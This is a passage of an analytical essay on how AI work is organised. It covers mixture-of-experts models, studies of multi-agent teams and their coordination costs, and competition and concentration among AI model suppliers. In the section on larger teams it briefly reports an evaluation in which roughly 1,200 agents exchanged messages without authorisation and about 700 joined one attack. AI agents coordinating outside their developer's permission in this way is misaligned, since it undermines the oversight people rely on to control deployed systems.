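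The experts are specialised, but they are not independent services. A company can replace one translation service with a competitor's if both accept the same requests. But an expert's input and output are lists of numbers that have meaning only inside its own network, so moving it to an unrelated model would produce nonsense. Experts also don't necessarily correspond to tasks that people would recognise. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Albert Jiang and colleagues describe a model with 47 billion parameters that uses 13 billion for each fragment. They found that fragments were assigned to experts in much the same way for biology papers as for philosophy papers. The patterns they did find related more to syntax than to subject.

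Mixtures of experts therefore support Drexler's claim that labour divides inside a large system and Hanson's claim that learned systems have structure. They are weak evidence for modularity, which requires parts that people can change separately. They fit Ngo's position best, since he expected training to produce useful divisions that people had not specified and might not understand.

### Products with several parts

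Modularity is clearer outside the network. Drexler expected neural networks to use conventional software much as people do, and they now do this routinely. A model that needs to multiply two large numbers can send them to a calculator. A developer can replace the calculator without retraining the model, as long as the new one accepts the same requests. The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun likewise relied on an ordinary compiler and test suite. McCluskey was right to expect modularity to remain valuable where machine learning connects to other software.

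Drexler also suggested that a system could match requests with services by representing both as lists of numbers, arranged so that similar tasks have similar lists, and sending each request to the nearest service. Real systems use many numbers, but suppose there are only two, the first measuring how much a task involves language and the second how much it involves mathematics. A request at (0.8, 0.2) is 0.14 away from a translation service at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.99 away from an algebra service at (0.1, 0.9), so the system sends it to the translation service.

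Companies route requests between models, but those models are not always specialised. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between two general-purpose models, a fast one and a slower one that reasoned for longer.

Drexler thinks events have supported his view. In a recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that people now organise AI agents around bounded tasks. His main evidence is a 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research that such systems increasingly achieve the best results. This is better evidence of a trend than of dominance. Having many components also doesn't mean that a system's services are narrow, because a product might use the same general model as planner, writer and critic.

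Drexler's better defence is that a general model can be given a narrow task. He discloses that he had Claude identify and summarise the core of his earlier essays, then directed the revisions and edited the result himself. Claude is a general model, but here it did a bounded job and Drexler kept control. This defence preserves the part of his argument that matters most for safety, but gives up the expectation that each kind of service would need its own system.

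One of Drexler's safeguards is to have competing planners and critics catch each other's mistakes. He recommends training them differently, but that helps less if they are all built from the same pretrained model, which makes the safeguard harder to achieve.

Someone or something must also decide how to combine the parts. Ngo argued that this job needs a broad understanding of the world and may involve long plans, so it would be hard to keep narrow. In many current products, a general-purpose model does it by interpreting the request, choosing the tools and judging the results. Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process once people could no longer improve on AI's decisions. Drexler thought the pressure to remove them would be weak for strategic decisions, because speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. How well they can evaluate it depends on how much they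 can check. Sumner, for example, read only some of the code when he directed the rewrite of Bun.

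## What happens when many AI agents work together

The theoretical case for a giant AI company depends on copies with the same aim coordinating easily. Developers can now test part of this assumption because they often give one job to several AI agents. In most of these experiments, the agents have no careers or budgets of their own to protect, so any remaining difficulty coordinating must have other causes.

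### Four ways to organise agents

Suppose a company wants a report on ten possible suppliers. One agent could research them in turn and keep everything it finds in a single record, so it wouldn't have to pass findings to another agent. But this is slow, and the record may outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

Ten independent agents could research one supplier each, and a program could join their answers at the end. This is faster, but every agent has to read the same background material. If that material is 20,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), the ten agents read 200,000 tokens in total. If one agent mistakes last year's prices for this year's, no other agent sees the mistake before it reaches the report.

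A coordinating agent could brief the others and check their work, and might notice, for example, that one supplier's prices look out of date. But it usually reads summaries, which can leave out an important detail. If it divides the work badly, every agent follows the bad plan.

The agents could also message one another, so an agent that finds a useful database can tell the rest. Writing and reading messages uses tokens, though, and the agents may convince one another of a false conclusion. Agents that share files can also make conflicting edits, as some copies of Claude did early in the Bun project.

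### Where teams of agents go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven such systems, including ChatDev, in which agents play the roles of staff at a software company. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude 3, six of the systems had failure rates between 41% and 87%. The systems faced different tests, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

In the April 2025 version of the study, experts read about 200 records of the agents' work, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Their agreement was low at first, at 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.88 after they rewrote the definitions. Poor specification of the task or the system accounted for 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 37%, and inadequate checking for 21%.

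Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not fix these problems, because even an organisation of sophisticated people can fail if its structure is bad. Their figures only partly support this. The most common failure, at 17%, was repeating a completed step, and in another 14% of cases an agent's action did not match its own reasoning. A single agent can make both mistakes. Withholding information from another agent, or ignoring what it said, made up only about 2%. There was no matched test of a single agent, so it is unclear how many failures the teamwork caused. Clearer roles and a new design improved ChatDev's results by 15.6%, so structure clearly mattered to some extent, but the system remained unreliable.

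Weak models caused some of the older failures. *MASLab* (2025) reports three tests of a multi-agent system that ran on a small model with 14 billion parameters. In two of them, more than half of the failures were formatting errors, in which the model's output was not in the form the next step required. A stronger model should make far fewer of these errors.

The agents in these systems mostly shared one workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares them with agents that work for different people and keep private records. Under its classification, repeated steps and lost conversation histories do not arise in the second group, because those failures need a shared process. Other failures arise only when the agents serve different people. Putting all the agents under one owner can therefore remove some coordination problems, but running them in a shared process can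 add others.

### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of teams with single agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and set-up, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every set-up had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

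The table shows average success rates on five of the six benchmarks. A few are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Agents under a coordinator | Agents that message one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
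| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, one agent succeeded 34% of the time, independent agents 35%, and agents under a coordinator 28%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful. Across all the tasks and team set-ups, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

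Teams also took more turns, or rounds of reasoning and response. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, independent agents 11.4, agents that messaged one another 26.1, and agents under a coordinator 27.7. A hybrid with both a coordinator and direct messages averaged 44.3 turns and succeeded on 45% of tasks, slightly fewer than the single agent's 47%. This is strong evidence that coordination takes today's agents more than a trivial amount of extra work, even when they have no reason to deceive each other.

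Some of the extra turns improved the work. Errors that came from forgetting an established fact fell to 8% with a coordinator, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents, even though coordinators rely on summaries, which could lose information. Coordination errors, such as misread messages, were about 2% with a coordinator and 3% with direct messages, but rose to 12% in the hybrid, which had the most complicated rules.

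Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra computation that failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, which is about 1.2 times as many. The independent agents had no chance to correct each other, because the program that joined their answers did not compare them or take a vote.

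Kim and colleagues concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Minecraft and software repair fit this rule, but the office tasks do not, since agents that messaged one another improved on a single agent's 63%. The statistical evidence for the rule also weakened when they corrected for the number of effects they tested. If the rule holds, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve, though people may respond by setting harder tasks.

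### What a larger budget buys

Anthropic reports a much larger benefit from the multi-agent research tool it sells. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans the research and hands parts of it to subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. This team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, which outsiders cannot repeat. For example, when asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split up the task and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

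The team also had more tokens to use. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, gave single agents and teams the same token budget. Anthropic says its system works mainly because it helps use enough tokens on a problem. In a separate web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

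The two results are therefore compatible. A team lets its owner put more computing into a job than one agent could usefully use, and finish the job sooner. Anthropic says running agents and searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. A team is worth paying for when the answer is valuable, but at least part of the gain comes from the extra computing rather than from efficient coordination.

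Anthropic also gives an example of agents misunderstanding each other without any conflict of interest. The lead agent at first gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The subagents had received the lead agent's exact words, but the instructions did not divide the work between them. Anthropic found that every subagent needed an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The lead agent also had to wait for the slowest subagent before continuing.

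The company advised against using teams for work with many dependencies, which in 2025 included most programming. The Bun project was an exception because the copies could translate most of its files separately.

### The gain from ten agents and from a hundred

A simple calculation shows why the best team size is limited. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours. Ninety of those hours are research that any number of agents can share equally. The other ten are a sequence of decisions that one agent has to make in order. The lead agent also spends six minutes, or 0.1 hours, briefing each added agent and reading its report.

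1 agent: 10 + 90 = 100 hours

10 agents: 10 + 90/10 + 9 × 0.1 = 19.9 hours

100 agents: 10 + 90/100 + 99 × 0.1 = 20.8 hours

Ten agents finish the job about five times as fast as one. A hundred agents are slightly slower than ten, because the lead agent spends almost ten hours communicating with them. If communication took no time, a hundred agents would need only 10.9 hours. But even an unlimited number would need at least ten hours, because extra agents don't shorten the sequence of decisions. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic has run into this limit with its own software, where human review of code has become the new bottleneck.

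The best team size in this example is the square root of the shared hours divided by the communication cost per agent:

√(90 / 0.1) = 30 agents, which finish in 15.9 hours

If communication took a tenth of the resources, the best team size would roughly triple, to about 95 agents. More efficient communication therefore allows larger teams, but the increase in size is less than proportional.

The owner could also add a tier of management. The lead agent briefs nine others, and then all ten brief nine more each at the same time. A hundred agents then spend 1.8 hours on communication instead of 9.9 and finish in 12.7 hours. But instructions and reports pass through a middle tier, where some content may be lost, as Williamson argued about human firms.

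This is close to the balance of costs and benefits that limits a firm, and some engineers make the comparison. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends using research on firm growth to decide how to enlarge agent systems. Communication overhead also gives agents a reason to divide work into parts with few links between them, the pattern Conway saw in human programmers.

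### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies of one model could coordinate perfectly and still make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent gets 20% of questions wrong, and nine agents vote on each answer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single agent.

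Real copies probably fall in between. Suppose that a flaw in their shared training misleads every copy on 10% of questions, and that each copy errs independently on one in nine of the rest. Each copy still gets 20% of answers wrong, but the majority vote of nine copies is now wrong about 10% of the time. Adding a thousand more copies would not bring the error rate below 10%, because voting corrects only the mistakes that the copies do not share.

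Nobody seems to have directly measured how often large teams of copies make the same mistakes. A simple test would be to ask many copies the same questions and count how often they give the same wrong answer. The indirect evidence is mixed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that different models fail in characteristic ways, which suggests that copies of one model share some weaknesses. Failed runs also often finished without an error signal, so an owner might not notice a mistake that all the copies had made.

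If shared mistakes were the main problem, a mixture of models should do better than copies of one. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures on web research. The mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model when they had a coordinator, but two points higher when the agents messaged each other directly. The researchers attribute most of that gain to the stronger model in the mixture. But the mixtures included weaker models, and the loss of ability may have hidden any benefit from variety. A better test would combine equally capable models with different training.

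Agents can also lose the benefit of variety when they talk to each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but they show why a vote taken after discussion may be less reliable than the same number of independent votes.

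Even perfectly loyal copies can therefore make identical mistakes, just as they still have to pay for communication.

### Larger teams and newer models

Most experiments have used small teams. Kim and colleagues went up to nine agents and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five when it had a coordinator. They also fitted a formula to the number of turns taken by teams of n agents:

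Turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula implies that doubling a large team would more than triple the number of turns it needs, and that a team of ten would need about 157 turns. Because the formula averages over very different set-ups, it is a poor guide for any particular one and an even worse one for a team of thousands.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) drew on Brooks's warning about late software projects and tested teams of up to 32 AI agents on building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which the researchers treat as the most efficient size. But total tokens kept rising as the team grew, so eight agents still used more than one. For example, if one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight use 60,000 each, the average falls but the total rises to 480,000. The researchers also tried a structure Brooks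 had recommended, with specialised roles around a coordinator. It matched existing systems on quality and token use but took longer.

They used a preview version of Kimi K2, which was not among the strongest models of 2026. Kim and colleagues checked their predictions against frontier models left out of their original analysis. The predictions for teams were off by about six percentage points on average, but this check covered only web research. There appears to be no full replication with models from mid-2026 or later, so it is unclear how much of the measured disadvantage would remain with better models.

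Better models could reduce the overhead of coordination by dividing work more sensibly and writing clearer instructions. They may also stop relying on text. Kim and colleagues mention research on models that directly share their internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. Copies of one model may have an advantage because the same activations should have much the same meaning in each copy. But faster communication would not remove the need to do some steps in order, and it could spread a shared mistake more quickly.

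Companies already run far more agents than these experiments did. In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. The figure alone is weak evidence of coordination, since agents on separate jobs may never need to exchange a message. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents in an evaluation had exchanged over 70,000 messages without authorisation and that about 700 had joined one attack. Agents can therefore coordinate in large numbers without their developer's permission, whether or not they do it efficiently.

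## Competition among suppliers of AI models

However many agents work together, some company has to train the model they run on. How widely ownership of these models is spread depends on how many companies can afford to train them, and the AI industry is now old enough to provide its own evidence on this. So far a few companies have competed hard with one another, and researchers disagree about whether this can last.

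### When one supplier is cheaper than several

A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the formal condition. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms could instead produce Q₁ and Q₂ that add up to Q, then:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways are the classic example, because a second line between two towns costs about as much to build as the first. AI models have similar costs, since training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. Suppose customers make 200 billion requests a year, each request costs 1p to answer, and a supplier has to spend £1 billion a year on training to stay up to date:

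1 supplier: £1bn + £2bn = £3bn, or 1.5p per request

2 suppliers: £2bn + £2bn = £4bn, or 2p per request

5 suppliers: £5bn + £2bn = £7bn, or 3.5p per request

Competition may also drive suppliers out of such a market. Two suppliers with identical models would undercut each other until the price was close to 1p, and neither would then recover its £1 billion. Once one of them left, the other could raise its price.

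The result depends heavily on the size of the market. With ten times as many requests, one supplier would spend £21 billion, or 1.05p per request, and five would spend £25 billion, or 1.25p. One supplier is still the cheapest, so the market still meets the formal definition. But five suppliers would add 19% to the total cost instead of 133%, and customers might gladly pay that for a choice of supplier.

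### Obsolescence, switching and copying

Railway track lasts for decades, so a new railway has to compete with one that paid for its track long ago. AI models go out of date much faster. When the next generation is due, the incumbent and the newcomer both have to pay for training, and last year's model gives the incumbent little protection. But rapid obsolescence also makes each extra supplier more expensive. In the smaller market above, a second supplier would add 9% to total costs if a £1 billion model lasted five years, and 33% if it lasted one year.

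A newcomer also needs customers who are willing to switch. Suppose the incumbent charges 3p per request and a newcomer with an equally good model charges 2.5p, which leaves the newcomer 1.5p after running costs. If every customer switches, the newcomer earns £3 billion and makes a £2 billion profit after paying for training. If habit or long contracts keep 80% of requests with the incumbent, the newcomer earns only £600 million and loses £400 million. The incumbent could also cut its price in response, so a newcomer has to expect to earn less than these amounts.

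Rivals may not need to spend £1 billion at all if they can copy the leader's methods. Suppose they can match its model for £50 million, but only after a delay, and that the leader charges 3p until they do and earns nothing above running costs afterwards:

Rivals match it after 6 months: £2bn earned − £1bn for training = £1bn profit

After 3 months: £1bn − £1bn = no profit

After 1 month: £0.33bn − £1bn = £0.67bn loss

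Copying keeps ownership dispersed, but if copying is too quick, nobody has a commercial reason to pay to develop the leading model.

### The case for expecting concentration

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a market in which developers were still competing, not one that was already a monopoly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that placed above the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' comparisons of answers from two models. The ranking implied that users would prefer the top model to the second only 55% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

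Korinek and Vipra worried that this competition was temporary. Many online platforms also began with years of costly competition, which ended when most rivals ran out of money and a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. In AI, the main pressure on competition comes from the cost of training. Spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled each year, and as that cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer suppliers.

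Suppose AI suppliers together take in £20 billion a year more than they spend on answering customers' requests, and each must spend £2 billion a year to keep up with the leaders. The market can support ten suppliers. If the cost of keeping up triples each year, it reaches £18 billion after two years. If the suppliers' combined surplus only doubles each year, it reaches £80 billion, which is enough for four suppliers. If the surplus also triples each year, the market can still support ten.

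Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether training costs or revenue would grow faster. OpenAI's revenue has kept pace so far. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. But revenue also has to cover the cost of running the models, so its growth is only a rough indication of how many suppliers the market can support.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whose work Goldstein and Salib summarise, argue that the developer of a popular model collects more data from users, which it can use to improve the model and attract still more users. They want governments to consider regulating AI companies somewhat like utilities, or funding competitors to them.

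### The case against natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are modest compared with what customers pay. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. The larger market in the first example illustrates the same point. A second training run still adds to the total cost, so the formal definition stands, but the comparison suggests that the waste is tolerable. However, it understates the cost of competing at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies were losing a lot of money, probably because of spending on research and growth, which a newcomer would also have to pay for to stay at the frontier.

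Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that developers who follow the leaders can spend less. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 performed far better than GPT-4 and slightly worse than OpenAI's best model at the time. Critics objected that the figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figure also leaves out research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for that research.

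There are two arguments for expecting followers to keep catching up. The first is that better training methods have halved the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a £1 billion model would cost £125 million to match after two years. The second is that extra computing brings diminishing returns. If ten times as much computing cuts errors by a tenth, a £100 million model that gets 20% of answers wrong would compete with a £1 billion model that gets 18% wrong.

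Small differences between models can still matter on long tasks. An AI agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the error rate is 2%. Customers with long tasks may therefore pay much more for the leading model even if a follower's model scores almost as well on short questions.

User data seems to matter less than early critics feared. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires many good problems whose answers a program can check, and engineers can produce these without a huge number of users. Korinek and Vipra also thought user data was not the main source of improvement.

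Goldstein and Salib add that customers may want several models, such as one for programming and another for mathematics. They also welcome some temporary market power at the frontier, because the profits earned before followers catch up reward companies for developing better models. They oppose price regulation for the same reason. This argument works only if followers are delayed, as with the six months in the copying example.

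Price competition would not necessarily produce many owners of AI systems. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible world in 2045 in which four AI companies have automated 6% of the economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition keeps it from overcharging customers and holds its profit to about 1% of revenue. The four companies still own the systems that do a large part of the world's work.

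### Frequent changes of lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one capabilities index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

This is good evidence that no model keeps a long lead, but it exaggerates how often one company overtakes another, because Epoch also counts the times a company's new model overtakes its own previous one. In one stretch, the lead passed from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1, then to Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then to OpenAI's o3 and then its o3-pro. Only two of those four changes were from one company to another. OpenAI held five of the six longest leads since March 2023.

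Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score, so some of the changes are also too small to mean much. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch's index by one point. In a later edition of the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. Both differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

The lead has kept changing since then. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record score of 167 in September 2026. On Artificial Analysis's index, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score in early September, but by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 had scored five points higher.

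### How far behind open models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models limit what other developers can charge for similar abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. Epoch AI reported in May that the gap had averaged four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026.

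The delay varies with the model and the test. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in June 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that on the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months before it. In the newest figure, from October 2026, Epoch AI puts open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't prove that the overall gap has widened.

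These delays are close to the six months in the copying example. They give the leaders some time to earn back what they spend, but not enough to rely on one model for years.

### Why a changing lead can coexist with concentration

A market can have a new leader every few weeks and still have very few suppliers. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of sales and adding the results. If four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the total is:

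40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A hundred equal companies would score 100. If the two largest companies swapped places every seven weeks, the score would stay at 3,000. Changes of lead show that the companies are competing, which benefits buyers, but they don't increase the number of companies.

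Judging by revenue, ownership appears to have become less dominated by one company. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023, while Google received 7%. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. These figures have different dates and omit other suppliers, so they do not give market shares. If they are roughly right, Anthropic's revenue has grown to about the size of OpenAI's.

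### Chips, cloud services and acquisitions

The market for computing is more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. That figure is old and excludes Google's own specialised chips, but Nvidia's position still looks strong. Fortune reported that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter ending in July 2026. Goldstein and Salib accept that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models, though they note that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to compete with Nvidia. The newsletter From the New World similarly argued in 2024 that start-ups were taking over specialised steps in building AI, and that hardware was closest to a monopoly.

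Developers also depend on a few companies for data centres. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year, 77% more than the year before. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are the largest sellers of cloud computing, and each has invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position against OpenAI. OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft, at least for selling its models. In September 2026 it said it would offer GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's.

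A large company can absorb a smaller rival without formally buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a model developer, and agreed to pay the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra link these deals to the rising cost of keeping up. Each deal weakened an independent developer, which supports their forecast.

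Two acquisitions in 2026 joined companies at different stages of the supply chain. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion, and had promised to leave it open. SpaceX, whose AI division develops the Grok models, bought Cursor, which makes a tool for programming with AI. Neither deal reduces the number of companies that develop leading models. But Nvidia could break its promise and favour models that run best on its own chips, and SpaceX could steer Cursor's users towards Grok.

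Joining two stages of a supply chain can also benefit customers, as when the engine and car makers in the earlier example merged and one profit margin replaced two. But executives sometimes buy companies mainly to run something larger, so the purchases alone do not show that AI firms work better when they own more of the supply chain.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

All of the evidence for continued rivalry rests on the assumption that followers can keep catching up. Korinek and Vipra describe how an "intelligence feedback loop" could stop them. If a company's best model speeds up its research, the company will develop the next model sooner, and that model will speed up its research further. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss this possibility, and the omission is the most serious gap in their case.

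On Epoch's index, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If two companies both improve at that rate and one starts three points ahead, the gap stays at three points. If better AI makes the leader's research 50% faster and its rival gets no such help, the leader gains 21 points a year, and the gap reaches 10 points after one year and 17 after two. The lead keeps growing only if the gains from better AI outweigh the increasing difficulty of further progress. Hanson expected developers to take the easy gains first, which would make a growing lead harder to sustain.

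A follower with a fixed delay could also fall further behind in ability. If models improve by 14 points a year, a four-month delay leaves the follower about five points behind. If everyone's progress became three times as fast, the same delay would leave it 14 points behind. The follower would still match each of the leader's models four months later, but the leader would have much more capable AI in the meantime.

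Leading developers report that AI is doing more of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people supervised the work and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

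Other evidence suggests that the loop is still weak. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the OpenAI agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published an independent test in which AI agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

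Public data do not yet show one company moving further ahead of the others. Epoch AI describes the rise in the leading score since September 2024 as linear, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it accelerate. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported their progress in automating research within weeks of each other, and if automation helps both equally, neither gains on the other. But public rankings mostly cover released models, and a company can use a better one internally. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The kind of lead that Korinek and Vipra fear could therefore begin before outsiders could measure it.

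Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring companies to share research results and to give outsiders quick access to their best tools. Either requirement would help trailing companies catch up but, as they acknowledge, could also spread dangerous abilities.

### Policies that favour large companies

Hanson's priority, by contrast, was to remove the policies that make technology firms larger. The four he listed in *How Lumpy AI Services?* work in different ways:

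- In a patent pool, companies let one another use their patents. A newcomer with no patents to offer may have to pay for licences or stay out.
- Complying with regulation has fixed costs. A £10 million bill takes 10% of revenue from a company with sales of £100 million, but 0.1% from one with sales of £10 billion.
- Taxes and rules that apply to trade between firms, but not within them, give a company a reason to buy its supplier.
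- Without common-carrier rules, the owner of a network can refuse to serve a competitor.

On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. A common-carrier rule could have required OpenAI to keep selling to Cursor on the same terms as to similar customers. Korinek and Vipra suggest a duty of this kind, modelled on American utility law.

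The case partly supports Hanson's reasoning, because a company that depends on another firm's model can lose access to it, and so has a reason to join a group that has its own. But OpenAI cut off Cursor's access only after a competitor had acquired Cursor, so the decision cannot have caused the acquisition. Without a common-carrier rule, some companies may also have a reason to stay independent, since joining a supplier's competitor could end their access to the supplier's model.

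Such a rule would not require the government to choose one supplier or set its prices, so Goldstein and Salib's objections to utility regulation apply to it less strongly. Enforcing it might still draw regulators into disputes about price, because a developer could evade a duty to sell by charging every customer more than a small company can afford. The rule would matter most if one developer gained a lasting lead. Cursor can replace OpenAI while several companies sell good models, but if there were only one leading model, a company that was refused access to it would have no comparable alternative.
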